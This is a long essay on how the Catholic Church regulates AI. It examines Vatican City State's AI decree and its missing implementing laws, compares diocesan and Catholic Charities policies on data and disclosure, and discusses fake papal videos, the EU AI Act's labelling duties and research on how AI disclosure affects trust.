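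Article 7 also sets no threshold for how much AI use requires a label. In the newsletter of the Governorate of Vatican City State, Davide Giordano, a member of its AI commission, gives beginners everyday examples of AI, including the phone keyboard that suggests the next word. If that counts as AI, article 7, read literally, would require the label on nearly every text a modern office produces, and readers would soon stop noticing it. A workable rule needs a threshold, which the decree leaves to later legislation.

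Article 7 also gives the Governorate exclusive rights, including the right of authorship, over content created with AI on the state's territory. Read literally, this would cover a poem that a tourist generates on a phone in St Peter's Square or, more realistically, a speech that a Curia official writes with AI in an office inside the Vatican walls. Article 1 probably excludes both, since the decree has effect only for the Governorate.

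### What the state's courts may do with AI

Article 12, the strictest in the decree, allows the courts to use AI only to organise and simplify judicial work and to research case law and legal scholarship. Only a magistrate may decide how to interpret the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and whether to adopt any measure. In Vatican law, magistrates include prosecutors as well as judges.

A clerk may therefore use software to schedule hearings, sort a case file or find earlier judgments, but a judge may not let a chatbot decide which of two witnesses is more credible or what sentence to impose. Much ordinary court work falls between these. For example, a summary of 400 pages of testimony simplifies the judge's work, but writing it involves choosing which statements to leave out, which is already part of assessing the evidence. A cautious judge would read the testimony itself and use the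 summary to find passages in it.

The guidelines also leave unclear whether a judge who has decided a case may ask a language model to write out the reasons. The judge would still have decided the outcome, but judges interpret the law in their reasons, and article 12 does not list drafting among the permitted uses.

Article 12 applies to Vatican City State's own courts, which hear civil and criminal cases. It does not bind the tribunals of the Holy See, such as the Roman Rota, or diocesan courts.

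### An example: visitor texts at the Vatican Museums

Article 8 would allow the Vatican Museums, for example, to use a language model to write wall texts and an audio guide for the Borgia Apartment, since these would help visitors enjoy the collection. The AI commission may give an opinion on the project, but the decree does not make its opinions binding. If the museums hire an outside firm for the audio guide, the firm has to follow the same rules as the staff.

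A curator then has to check the drafts, because article 3 requires correct and reliable results and language model output sometimes contains made-up dates and patrons. The finished texts must carry the "IA" label and comply with the state's 2017 copyright law, and they belong to the Governorate. If the audio guide answers visitors' questions and stores them, the data protection rules also apply.

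Alexander VI himself is a harder case, because historians remember him for his children, his mistresses and the careers he arranged for his relatives. Article 7 forbids AI content that damages the honour or reputation of "the Supreme Pontiff" or the Church, while article 5 says the use of AI must not compromise truthfulness or completeness. The ban in article 7 is probably meant to stop forged pictures and quotations of a living pope, and an accurate account of a dead one should be safe. But the wording does not make that distinction, so a nervous curator might leave out any mention of the mistresses.

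The curator would also have to guess whether to use the label if she rewrote every sentence of the machine's draft, or if she wrote the Italian text herself and used a model to translate it into Korean. Article 7 refers to the "reproduction, extraction and creation" of content, which could include a translation. Many visitors who do not read Italian would not know what "IA" stands for.

### The commission and the missing laws

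Article 14 gives oversight to a commission of five Governorate officials: two from the Legal Office, two from telecommunications and information systems, and one from security and civil protection. The Governorate's Secretary General presides. Members serve for three years, after which the Governorate's president can renew or replace them. The commission drafts the laws and regulations to implement the guidelines, gives opinions on proposals to test or use AI, and warns the state's governing bodies about risks. It must report every six months on the impact of AI in the state. The museums, the health service and the courts have no seat, and neither does anyone from outside the Governorate. The commission is therefore much less independent than the supervision Leo recommends to other states.

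Sister Raffaella Petrini, president of the Governorate of Vatican City State, probably appointed the members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence between March and December 2025. The official notice, the Governorate's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, has no date. However, she made the appointments as president, a post she took up in 2025, on 1 March according to Spazio Spadoni's *Sister Raffaella Petrini, the first woman to head the Vatican governorship*. The decree was therefore in force for at least two months before the commission had any members. The Governorate's newsletter on AI, nominally for July to September 2025 but completed after 5 December, reports that the commission "has already convened" and identifies two members, Giordano and Andrea Tripoli.

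The commission should have written at least one report by now, and perhaps three. None appears among the AI items on the Governorate of Vatican City State's website, which cover the appointments, conferences in Geneva, Milan and Boston, and a seminar at the Holy See's labour office. The decree does not require publication, so there may be reports that only the Governorate has seen.

The promised laws are also missing. Article 15 set a deadline of twelve months, which ran out at the end of 2025. The Governorate of Vatican City State's online list of general laws includes the constitution of July 2026, but the only AI text among its recent entries is the decree itself. Under the Holy See's *Decreto del Sommo Pontefice Francesco relativo alla pubblicazione di provvedimenti normativi* (2024), the state publishes its laws by posting them on that website and at several places in the Vatican. A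 regulation could be in another section of the site, but a general law on AI would be hard to overlook. The Pillar still referred to "eventual legislation" in August 2026.

The laws that would settle the harder questions are now almost a year late, and the Governorate has given no reason in its announcements on AI. In the meantime, the state's lawmakers have issued rules on public tenders and a law on administrative fees, and Leo has replaced the constitution. Nicolás Sans and colleagues praised the Vatican's agility because the decree took effect only fifteen days after it was signed.

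The Governorate reports mostly practical activity. In its newsletter, it describes AI courses for staff at several levels, which had been running for more than a year, and warns about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. It also says that foreign companies managing sensitive state data on their own servers is unacceptable, and it intends to look at AI systems it could run itself. The decree does not mention commercial chatbots, so a ban on sending them such data would go further than the decree does.

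### How good a test case the city state is

The Pillar's comparison between the city state and the universal Church is strongest when applied to the pope's own role. Under article 10 of the new constitution, laws that the Pontifical Commission approves go to the pope before promulgation. An AI law would therefore go to Leo, who would have to consider, for instance, how much help from a machine makes a text "IA". He would face the same question if he wrote a canon on disclosure.

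Vatican City State differs from most of the Church in having a small territory and a single employer. Petrini heads both the body that makes the state's laws and the administration that applies them. The closest equivalent elsewhere in the Church is a bishop's own office, where the bishop is also both lawmaker and employer. Outside that office, parishes often buy their own software, and religious orders run schools and hospitals under their own superiors.

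The decree also has no articles on preaching, the sacraments or religious education, which are outside the Governorate's responsibilities. The city state therefore can't serve as a test of AI rules on those subjects.

Vatican City State's experience is more useful as a lesson in drafting. A bishop could adopt the duty to inform patients almost word for word for a Catholic clinic. If he copied the label rule, he would need to add a threshold and a label that people understand. The Governorate has its own lawyers, an IT department and a small territory, yet it missed its one-year deadline for producing its laws. If Leo gave every diocese a year to write rules on AI, as Francis did with systems for reporting abuse, he should expect many to be late.

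Nobody outside the Governorate can yet tell whether the decree has changed what people do, because there is no public information on how many texts carry the label or whether the commission has ever advised against a project. The half-yearly reports might contain some of this information. Even if the Governorate keeps them private, its observer on the Inter-Dicasterial Commission could share them with that commission before it finishes its own guidelines.

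## The AI policies of dioceses and Catholic charities

Some dioceses have written AI rules without waiting for the commission in Rome. The Pillar surveyed American dioceses in August 2026 and found that few had published a policy and some were still working on one. In San Bernardino, California, a committee will "continue to craft" guidelines for the use of AI in ministry, according to the diocese's news outlet, Inland Catholic Byte. Outside the United States, two Brazilian archdioceses issued rules in 2026, and the Austrian bishops' conference adopted a national framework in November.

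### Five policies compared

The Archdiocese of Seattle's *Archdiocesan AI Policy* (2026) covers parishes and schools. The Archdiocese of Los Angeles' *Artificial Intelligence and the Use of Generative AI* is a section of its administrative handbook, dated November 2025 and August 2026. The Diocese of Biloxi, in Mississippi, has had a policy since January 2026. The Archdiocese of São Paulo's *Diretrizes Pastorais da Arquidiocese de São Paulo* (2026) deals with social media in general, and two of its 21 sections concern AI. *Brazil archbishop establishes rules for use of AI in archdiocesan communications* (Narjara, EWTN News) describes the rules on AI in Church communications that the archbishop of Aracaju, in north-eastern Brazil, issued in August 2026.

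| | Archdiocese of Seattle | Archdiocese of Los Angeles | Biloxi, as described by The Pillar | Archdiocese of São Paulo | Aracaju, as described by Narjara |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it covers | Staff, teachers and volunteers in parishes and schools | All who "work, volunteer, or minister" and use generative AI for archdiocesan business, even on their own devices | Diocesan employees | Clergy, seminarians, pastoral leaders and others who represent the Church online | Priests, deacons, lay ministers and "the entire people of God" |
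| Approved tools | Microsoft Copilot and Magisterium; others need "documented approval" | Tools that the workplace provides; others need "prior approval" | Only with a supervisor's "express authorization" | No list | No list of tools, but nine permitted uses, mostly in design |
| Confidential data | Free platforms "must never be used" for it | No "Restricted Information" in tools that nobody has approved | AI systems never get access to it | No rule on chatbots; official secrets need authorisation to share | None reported |
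| Human review | A person approves all AI content before anyone publishes or relies on it | Users must "thoroughly review" outputs | A person reviews and verifies all AI content | A qualified person reviews it and whoever publishes it takes responsibility | "Mandatory human review" of art before publication |
| Disclosure | None | No duty on staff; auditors may label outputs | A clear label showing how AI helped | Required for significant use ("uso significativo") that shapes the result or may raise doubts about authenticity | A label on "any and all content" that AI generates or manipulates |
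| Homilies | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule reported, but AI may not write the first draft of a text | Preachers may not delegate them to automated systems | None reported |
| Images | No specific rule beyond human review | No use of a person's likeness without "express permission" | No pictures of minors in AI systems | Label them; no fake photographs of historical scenes | No synthetic clergy in place of real photographs |
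| Penalties | None | None in the policy; users must report violations | None reported | None | None reported |

The three American policies deal mainly with office software, and their longest clauses concern data leaks and unapproved products. The two Brazilian documents deal with communication, so they cover fake pictures and voices in more detail and include very little on what office staff may type into a chatbot. To cover both subjects, a diocese would have to combine Seattle's data rules with something like Aracaju's image rules.

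The five documents also differ in legal force. Gulf Pine Catholic's *Decree of Promulgation* (2025) reports that Bishop Kihneman of Biloxi put his policy into force by decree, which makes it diocesan law. The archbishop of Aracaju issued his rules himself with the words "we hereby establish", which suggests that they are law too. São Paulo's cardinal approved and recommended his guidelines, which end with a formal promulgation, but readers are also invited to treat them as more than a set of norms. The Los Angeles policy allows the archdiocese to change it "without notice", which is normal for an employer's handbook but not for a Church law.

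None of the five has its own scale of penalties. Los Angeles comes closest to an enforcement system, because anyone who learns of a violation must report it promptly, and the archdiocese forbids retaliation against those who do. Seattle's technology staff periodically review the tools in use. In both places, an employee who ignored the policy would presumably face ordinary workplace discipline.

Local policies vary widely on drafting with AI. The Archdiocese of Denver allows staff to use ChatGPT and to draft emails and lesson plans with AI, according to The Pillar, while employees in Biloxi may use AI to proofread an email but not to draft it. The Diocese of Orange, next to Los Angeles, allows AI for parish bulletins, podcasts, children's videos and liturgical planning. The Diocese of Paterson, in New Jersey, says offices should archive all AI outputs under its ordinary record-keeping policy,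 a rule few others seem to have considered. The archive would help anyone who later needed to know how an office had reached a decision, but it would also mean keeping many discarded drafts.

The Archdiocese of Seattle leaves approval of new AI tools to the pastor, the principal or whoever handles technology locally. A parish employee who wants a new tool submits a written request describing its purpose and the data involved. Somebody at the parish must then examine the licence, the supplier's privacy terms and data retention, and whether the product fits Catholic teaching. A large high school may have staff who can do this, but a pastor with a part-time secretary probably does not, and may stay with Copilot, which the archdiocese has already approved. The other approved tool, Magisterium, is a research assistant trained on Catholic texts. Staff may use it to find Church teaching or prepare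 religious education, but not to counsel people or decide who is ready for a sacrament.

### A parishioner's case in a public chatbot

Suppose a man who has lost his job and started drinking again asks a Seattle parish for help with his rent. To answer him, the parish secretary opens a free chatbot on her phone, pastes in two pages of the pastor's notes and asks for a short, kind reply.

The notes leave her phone and go to servers that the chatbot's owner runs or rents. Encryption can protect them on the way, but the model has to process readable text to answer, so the company receives the whole case. It will normally save the conversation in her account. Depending on its terms and her settings, it may also use the conversation to train later models, and its staff or contractors may read some conversations to check quality. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training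 data, although a stranger can't look up the notes in a model as they could in a file. A more ordinary danger is that hackers could steal the stored copy or a court could order the company to hand it over.

The parish has little control after that. If the secretary used a personal account, the pastor can't see the conversation or delete it, and she keeps it when she changes jobs. The Los Angeles rule that staff must log in with a work address gives the employer some control over the account, though it does not retrieve anything from the company.

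The secretary has broken at least two of the Archdiocese of Seattle's rules by using a tool without documented approval and putting sensitive information into a free platform. The archdiocese's list of information that must never go into such a platform includes "pastoral communications or counseling information", sacramental records, donor data and medical information. If the company trains a model on the notes, that would break a third rule, which forbids using parishioner data to train public models "under any circumstances". In Los Angeles, the notes would count as Restricted Information because they identify him.

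Copilot would be safer, because the archdiocese has a contract for it. According to Seattle's policy, paid services for organisations usually have clear terms on who owns the data, and suppliers typically do not train public models on it. But the notes would still go to Microsoft, and Seattle requires "explicit authorization and safeguards" before any AI system processes sensitive data. Los Angeles is more permissive. It bans entering Restricted Information only on platforms that neither the archdiocese nor the person in charge has provided or approved, so a secretary there could paste the same notes into an approved one. The Pillar's account of Biloxi's ban mentions no such exception.

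An approved tool can also create a new privacy problem. To catch misuse, the Archdiocese of Los Angeles allows its technology staff to "monitor and document all GenAI Tool inputs and outputs". Some such check is needed, but a complete log would include the man's drinking and his unpaid rent, so diocesan technicians could read what he had told only his pastor. A better rule would limit who may open the log and how long the diocese keeps it.

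The secretary may not solve the problem by deleting his name. In its section on pastoral stories, the Archdiocese of São Paulo warns that circumstantial details can let the person concerned, or other people, recognise the case. In a small parish, people could probably identify a laid-off bus driver with four children and a sick wife without his name. The archdiocese also reminds priests in that section that they may not reveal anything from confession, directly or indirectly, so a priest could not type it into any chatbot, even one his diocese had approved. Court files have their own secrecy rules.

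Canon 220 protects a person's good reputation and their right to protect their own privacy, even where a diocese has no AI policy. The secretary might not have harmed the man's reputation if nobody he knows ever sees the notes. The case on privacy is stronger, because he gave the pastor the information to get help and never agreed that a software company should have it. But the canon does not define privacy, so a Church authority would have to decide whether storing the notes on a company's server violates his privacy if nobody reads them.

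His consent would probably remove the problem under canon 220, but Seattle's policy, which has no exception for consent, would still rule out the free chatbot. Leaving out that exception is sensible, because a man asking for rent money cannot easily refuse.

If he objects afterwards, canon 221 lets him defend his rights before the competent Church authority, probably by writing to the pastor or the bishop. Canon 220 itself carries no penalty. The diocesan policy is more useful to him because it gives the secretary a specific instruction before she pastes anything. Most parish staff have never read canon 220, and those who have might not connect it with a chatbot.

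### The Catholic Charities USA guide

Charities handle more information of this kind than most parishes do, because clients often have to describe their income, health and family troubles to get help. Catholic Charities USA is the national membership organisation for the local Catholic Charities agencies, some of which are departments of a diocese and some separate non-profit corporations. Its *An Exciting and Fearsome Tool* (2026), named after a phrase of Pope Francis, is a nineteen-page ethics guide for the leaders of these agencies.

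Catholic Charities USA published its AI guide on 13 August, describing it as "not intended to be prescriptive", so member agencies do not have to follow it. The guide gives leaders questions to ask and documents to consult before they buy an AI product. Agencies must still comply with civil privacy law and any AI policy their own management has adopted, and a diocesan department is normally subject to the diocese's policy as well. The guide also quotes a binding provision of a law that Benedict XVI issued in 2012, which forbids Catholic charities to accept commitments that could compromise Catholic principles in their work. A contract with an AI company could be such a commitment.

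The guide's most practical advice is that clients should be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot. It suggests not giving AI tools names, genders or invented personalities, and avoiding phrases such as "I'm proud of you", "I'm thinking" and "I apologize", and even the pronoun "I". Popular chatbots use "I" constantly, so an agency that followed this advice would have to configure its product carefully, and the supplier might not allow it. A plain notice at the start would be much easier, although a lonely client may forget it after twenty minutes of friendly conversation.

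The guide is as strict on privacy as any diocesan policy. It says agencies must keep client information "absolutely secure" and warns that some AI applications sell the data they collect or reserve the right to do so. It also cautions against making decisions about clients with software that profiles people solely by their past behaviour, because charities exist partly to help people change. The advice on images is also specific to charities. A synthetic photograph of a poor family is cheap and needs nobody's consent, but it can reproduce stereotypes that critics call "poverty porn".

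Other recommendations would be harder to carry out. The guide lists fourteen questions about the worldview of AI developers and owners, including whether they think AI may become conscious and deserve rights, whether they oppose regulation, and whether they "openly deride Catholicism or its leaders". It also advises caution about buying from firms that obstruct unions or have too much market power. It sets no threshold for rejecting a supplier, and an agency that applied all of this strictly might have few products left. A director could still use the questions to compare two suppliers, which may be all they were meant for.

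The guide supports labels for AI content, but mostly by quoting Leo's message for the 2026 World Day of Social Communications, which called for AI content to be "clearly marked" and distinguished from human work. It does not propose wording for a label or specify how much use of AI should require one. It also does not cite *Magnifica humanitas*, so the text was probably finished before the encyclical appeared in May. Catholic Charities USA plans to update the guide as the technology changes.

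Catholic Charities USA also has its own AI policy, which is firmer than the guide. The passages quoted in the guide require a "thorough evaluation" of a tool's security before anyone uses it, and training for all new employees. Copying those two clauses might give a small agency with no policy more practical help than the fourteen questions would.

### The Pillar's two claims about dioceses

The Pillar argued in August that existing diocesan policies "do not seem to consistently require" disclosure of AI use. Its survey found that few American policies require a label, and neither Seattle nor Los Angeles requires staff to use one. In Los Angeles, students must cite AI when they use it for schoolwork, but archdiocesan employees do not have to cite it when they write press releases. The archdiocese's technology staff may label AI outputs during an audit, but do not have to.

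The American diocese of Biloxi imposes a general duty to disclose AI use, and smaller Catholic organisations can do the same. Catholic Climate Covenant, an American environmental non-profit, requires users to "disclose and describe" their use of AI at the end of the content. São Paulo and Aracaju also require disclosure, but their thresholds differ. If a parish in Aracaju publishes a poster with an AI-generated background, it has to label the poster. In São Paulo, the text of the same poster might need no label if AI had only corrected the spelling, since that would not be significant use. Dioceses therefore differ both in whether they require disclosure and in how much AI use triggers it, so a common standard would have to set the threshold.

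There is much less evidence for The Pillar's other claim, that some dioceses are probably looking to Rome for a framework or for backing. The Pillar named no diocese, and none of the policies includes a request for a universal law. They do rely on Rome for principles. The Aracaju rules draw on the encyclical and on Leo's communications message, and Los Angeles attaches a long note on papal statements. Seattle expects to update its policy as "technology and Church guidance evolve". The Diocese of Orange has an AI council of nine clergy and staff, including the head of its tribunal. The council meets every quarter and updates its guidebook for several reasons, including changes in Church guidance.

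This shows that dioceses would use guidance from Rome if they had it, but they have also gone ahead without it. Cardinal Czerny wants the commission to learn from what dioceses are already doing. The dioceses most likely to be waiting for Rome are those with no policy, and they have published nothing that explains why they don't have one. Some may want Rome to act first, while others may not have thought about AI at all.

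American dioceses have no detailed national model either. A one-page list of principles from the USCCB, the US bishops' conference, includes privacy and transparency but sets no rules for Church offices. Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church’s efforts to address AI* (2026) reports that the conference's task force is talking to technology companies and planning work on Catholic education and public policy. The education work could eventually help Catholic schools write their policies.

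### Universal rules or local ones

A universal law would make the Church more consistent. A priest who moves from Los Angeles to Biloxi today would have to start labelling parish newsletters produced with AI's help and stop using AI for first drafts. Parishioners cannot easily know which standard applies to what they read, especially online, where they may see material from a dozen dioceses in a day. The man whose notes went into the chatbot has the same right to privacy everywhere, so it is hard to justify giving him less protection because his diocese has not written a policy.

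Support from Rome would matter most for unpopular rules. A ban on AI first drafts makes more work for staff every day, and a bishop who imposes one will hear that the next diocese is more relaxed. If the rule came from the pope, the bishop could at least answer that he had no choice. Bishops would need this support more for rules on labels and drafting than for rules on confidential data, where the American policies already share the main rule and few people would defend doing otherwise. A universal data rule would mainly help people in dioceses that have no policy.

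The first argument for local rules is subsidiarity, because some dioceses can manage the task themselves. Orange, for example, has kept a detailed guidebook up to date. Subsidiarity can also apply below the level of the bishop, and the Catholic Charities guide uses it to argue that agencies should ask their staff before introducing AI. But the same principle counts against Seattle's system in small parishes, where a pastor may be unable to assess a software licence. The archdiocese or a group of dioceses could assess each licence once for everybody.

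Differences in civil law are a stronger reason. The *Data Protection Policy* of the Diocese of Wrexham, in Wales, makes the diocese the sole data controller under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even for what its parishes do. A controller is legally responsible for how personal data is used, so the diocese would have to answer for a parish secretary's mistake with a chatbot. Brazil has its own data protection law, which São Paulo cites in its rules on images and personal information. The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but it has separate ones for particular kinds of data, such as health and school records. A universal canon could ban the disclosure of confidential information, but it could not set a deadline for reporting leaks or specify whose consent a diocese needs without conflicting with the law somewhere.

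Tools also change faster than Church law. Los Angeles describes the products in its policy as "some 2025 examples", and the policy's page has two dates less than nine months apart. If the pope had added a list of safe chatbots to the Code of Canon Law in 2024, it would be out of date now. A ban on entering confidential information into unapproved systems should last much longer, because it does not depend on which company leads or what its latest model can do.

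National rules may be a good compromise, because civil law is mostly national. EWTN News' *Austrian bishops adopt first rules for AI in the Church* (2026) reports that the Austrian framework limits AI to a supporting role in the sacraments, preaching, liturgy and pastoral care. The pope could give every bishops' conference a mandate to make binding rules on AI. He could require each country's rules to protect confidential data and include a disclosure standard, and leave the details to the bishops who know the local law.

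Each diocese would still have to choose its own software. Large dioceses like Los Angeles have technology departments to do this. For a diocese without one, a list of vetted products from its bishops' conference, with someone to keep it current, would probably be more useful than another statement of principles.

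## Disclosing the use of AI in Church documents and media

No universal Church law requires anyone to tell readers that a language model wrote part of a pastoral letter, a catechism or a diocesan budget. The Pillar noted this gap in August and suggested that Leo could add "some regular disclosure" to Book III of the Code of Canon Law. Book III governs the Church's teaching office (*munus docendi*) and covers preaching, religious education, Catholic schools, books and media.

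Book III already requires one kind of notice, the *imprimatur*. Catechisms, prayer books and some other religious works need a Church authority's permission before publication, and under canon 830 the permission must give his name, the place and the date. The imprimatur shows who approved a book but not how the author wrote it. A notice about AI could appear beside it, and not only in printed books, because canon 824 extends these rules to other writings meant for the public.

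Book III is a poor place for a rule on disclosure in Church "documents and policies", which The Pillar also had in mind. Budgets, personnel policies and decrees merging parishes are acts of government, so a chancery official could fairly say that a canon on teaching did not apply to them. To cover those texts, Leo would need a separate law or a second canon, perhaps near canon 474, which requires the signature of the bishop or his vicar for diocesan acts with legal effect to be valid. For the dicasteries, he could change the Curia's own regulations instead.

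### What the Holy See has written about transparency

The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova* (2025) contains the broadest statement on disclosure. No. 84 calls it "a decisive guideline" that the use of AI "should always be transparent and never misrepresented". The sentence concerns education and research, and it ends a paragraph about students who trust false output. Read without that context, it would require a notice even on emails that software had spell-checked.

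Other paragraphs apply more widely. No. 62 says people should never misrepresent AI as a person, and that doing so for fraud is a grave ethical violation. A diocesan help line whose chatbot signed its messages "Sister Mary" would go against this even if all its answers were correct. No. 89 says anyone who produces or shares AI content should check that it is true. None of these paragraphs specifies what a Church office should print on its documents.

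Leo XIV (2026) came closer to a rule in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for that year's World Day of Social Communications. He told media and communication companies that they earn public trust "by accuracy and transparency", and then that AI content should be "clearly marked". This seems to apply to the pope's own media too, since the Dicastery for Communication runs a news site, a radio station and a video service.

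The message is still an exhortation and would need revision before it could become law. It covers all content "generated or manipulated by AI", which could include a photograph whose colours an editor adjusted with AI software. The Governorate's "IA" label has the same problem.

### Fake videos of the pope

Leo has himself been a victim of unlabelled AI. On 21 May 2025, less than two weeks after his election, Vatican News warned readers in several languages about a 36-minute video in which he appeared to praise Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. The Southern Cross' *Vatican Warns about Fake Pope Quotes and Videos* (2025) reports that somebody manipulated real footage and added an AI voice whose accent is not Leo's. The video had at least a million views before YouTube closed the account, according to Catholic World Report's *Vatican struggles against spread of ‘deepfake’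 images of Pope Leo XIV* (2025).

Full Fact's *Clip of Pope Leo XIV addressing Burkina Faso leader is fake* (2025) found that the first person to share the edited clip had attached a note calling it fiction, but it then spread on social media as a real speech. A notice in a caption is easy to lose because anyone who copies the video can leave out the caption.

By September 2025 the Dicastery for Communication had reported hundreds of accounts, mostly on YouTube, for posting fakes of Pope Leo. Catholic World Report found that the dicastery was receiving dozens of reports a day and had said it could not publicly refute every fake. One video, in which Leo supposedly spoke about the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk, drew more than 445,000 views in a week. Synthetic photographs of the pope falling down a flight of stairs were convincing enough that an acquaintance asked him whether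 he was all right.

The platforms do act when a large news organisation complains. The news agency AFP showed YouTube 26 channels that mostly posted AI-generated papal content, and YouTube closed 17 of them. TikTok removed 11 accounts with more than 1.3 million followers combined, according to eNCA's *AI-generated Pope sermons flood YouTube, TikTok*. But the fakes have continued. When Leo went into hospital in Rome in October 2026, AI images purported to show him in his room, according to Famiglia Cristiana's *Il Papa della Magnifica Humanitas in ospedale* (2026).

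Canon law can do very little about these forgeries, since people who make them for clicks will ignore it. The Dicastery for Communication has instead told Catholics to look for papal quotations on the Vatican's own websites: "If it is not there, it is most probably a fake." This advice only works if people can trust what they find there. Suppose the dicastery cloned Leo's voice to dub his speeches into Portuguese. The recordings would be official and the words would be his, but the voice would be synthetic. Without a notice, a careful Catholic could reasonably take a real recording for a fake, or get used to accepting synthetic recordings of the pope. Preventing this confusion is a better reason for a disclosure rule than the hope of stopping forgers.

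A digital signature would help more against forgery. The dicastery would compute a short code from each video file and encrypt it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the file came from the dicastery and that nobody had altered it since. Signing files would be a much smaller job than building the "truth engine" that some people online have speculated the Vatican is developing to verify information, of which Axios found no public evidence. A signature would prove who published a video but not whether AI had helped to make it, so the dicastery would still need labels.

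### Machine translation at St Peter's Basilica

The clearest example of AI in the Holy See's own communication is at St Peter's Basilica, which announced live AI translation of the Mass in February 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that worshippers scan a QR code at the entrance and receive the translation as text and audio in their phone's browser. The system uses Lara, a translation AI from the company Translated, which advertises the service in *St. Peter’s Basilica Delivers Holy Mass in 60 Languages Through Lara Interpreter*.

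Cardinal Mauro Gambetti, the basilica's archpriest, publicly introduced the service as a tool to help people understand the liturgy, and the supplier presented it as AI. But a pilgrim from Seoul who scans the code on a Sunday morning has probably read neither announcement, so the notice that matters to her is the one on her phone.

The notice should also state what kind of translation this service provides. Bishops' conferences prepare the official translations of the prayers at Mass, and Rome approves them after long arguments about single words. A machine translating the priest's Italian as he speaks may produce different wording. A worshipper would learn more from "Automatic translation, not the official text of the Mass" than from "AI". The decree on AI in Vatican City State probably does not require even the "AI" label, because the Fabric of Saint Peter, which looks after the basilica,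 is not part of the Governorate.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Whatever the pope decides, many Catholic organisations must follow the disclosure rule in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. When the EU amended the act a few days earlier, it postponed several deadlines but not this one, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. AI companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

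Companies that build AI must make chatbots identify themselves as AI and must mark what their systems generate. Organisations that use AI ("deployers" in the law) have two duties that matter for Church media. They must label deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio or video that could pass as authentic). They must also label AI text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

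For the exception to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, require the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, and neither is quick approval from an editor who has not engaged with the text. The exception no longer applies if someone has AI rewrite part of the text after the editor signs off. The organisation should also publish the name or office of whoever is responsible, with contact details.

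A diocese in Austria or Germany is a deployer when its staff write press releases with AI, and the diocese, not the employee, has the duty to disclose this. If it didn't, anyone could complain to the national regulator, which can impose fines of up to €15 million, with lower limits for small businesses. The law also applies to organisations outside the EU that expect people in the EU to use their AI output. Vatican News publishes in German, French and Polish, so it appears to be covered under the European Commission's interpretation. However, a national regulator is unlikely to try to fine the Holy See, which is sovereign under international law.

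A diocesan newspaper should find it easy to use the exception to labelling. The EU's voluntary code of practice lets media organisations rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A parish that publishes chatbot output without review has no such procedures and would have to label it.

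*EU Says Pope Leo's AI Vision Mirrors Europe's Own Rules* (Camara, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman who told EWTN News in June that "we could not agree more" with Leo's vision of AI. But EU law requires less labeling than Leo asks for. His message has no exception, as EU law does, for text that an editor has checked. The EU rule also covers only text on matters of "public interest", which leaves out much of what the Church publishes. A bishop's letter on migration probably counts, but a meditation on the rosary probably does not, and a book of AI-written prayers could be sold in Europe without a label. The Church would need its own rule for devotional and doctrinal texts, where many readers would most want to know whether AI was used.

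### One press statement under two rules

Suppose a diocese plans to announce that it will close two schools. The communications officer uses an approved AI tool to find enrolment figures in ten years of reports, draft the announcement and suggest a quotation from the bishop. She checks the figures and rewrites about half of the draft. The bishop approves the text, including his quotation. She then uses the tool to translate the text into Spanish, which nobody in the office can read, and a colleague uses it to shorten the English version for the website.

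A strict rule, modelled on Aracaju's label for everything that AI generates or manipulates, would treat these steps very differently from a lenient rule modelled on Article 50.

| What the AI tool did | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected spelling | No notice, if the rule exempts trivial changes | No notice |
| Found the enrolment figures | Notice, if the rule covers research | No notice |
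| Wrote the first draft | Notice | No notice, because the officer checked the substance |
| Suggested the bishop's quotation | Notice | No notice, because the bishop approved it |
| Translated the statement into Spanish | Notice | Notice, unless someone who reads Spanish checks it |
| Shortened the approved text | Notice | Notice, unless someone reviews it again |

Under the strict rule, the statement needs a notice covering five uses of AI. This would give a parent details about the diocese's software when she wants to know why her daughter's school is closing. The lenient rule requires a notice only on the two versions that nobody checked, which are the most likely to contain a mistake. A wrong closing date in the Spanish text would do more harm than a paragraph that AI drafted and a person checked well.

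Under the European Commission's guidelines, AI companies must mark summaries and substantial rewrites as AI output, but not translations, which count as minor changes like grammar corrections. Publishers have a separate duty to label AI text, and in the guidelines' examples, the translation that needs no label is one that a person has reviewed. A Church rule could require a notice on any AI translation that nobody has checked.

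The bishop's quotation is the most sensitive part of the statement because readers will assume that he said it, or at least thought it. Bishops have approved quotations written by press officers for decades, and popes have relied on ghostwriters for much longer texts. The German Jesuit Oswald von Nell-Breuning drafted most of *Quadragesimo anno*, Pius XI's 1931 encyclical on the economy, and the encyclical did not say so. If the pope's signature was enough to make that text his own, a bishop can reasonably ask why his signature should not be enough for text written by a chatbot.

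A decree drafted by AI should have the same legal authority as one drafted by a person, because it binds people through the bishop's signature. But the Jesuit who drafted text for Pius believed what he wrote and could explain it to him if asked, whereas a language model can write fluently of sorrow over a school closure when nobody involved has felt any. The simplest solution would be for the bishop to supply two sentences of his own. If he has no time, the diocese could leave out the quotation.

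The lenient rule also depends on the officer's review, and readers cannot tell how thorough that review was. A diocese that adopted this rule should keep a short record of who checked each text and what they checked it against, so that there is something to examine if someone later complains.

### Whether labels lower trust

Labelling AI use could make people trust a diocese less, and the experimental evidence mostly supports this concern. In the thirteen experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants judged professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others who either disclosed that they had used AI or did not. In all thirteen, participants had less trust in those who disclosed it. Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading was about 16% lower when the professor disclosed it. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not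 remove the effect.

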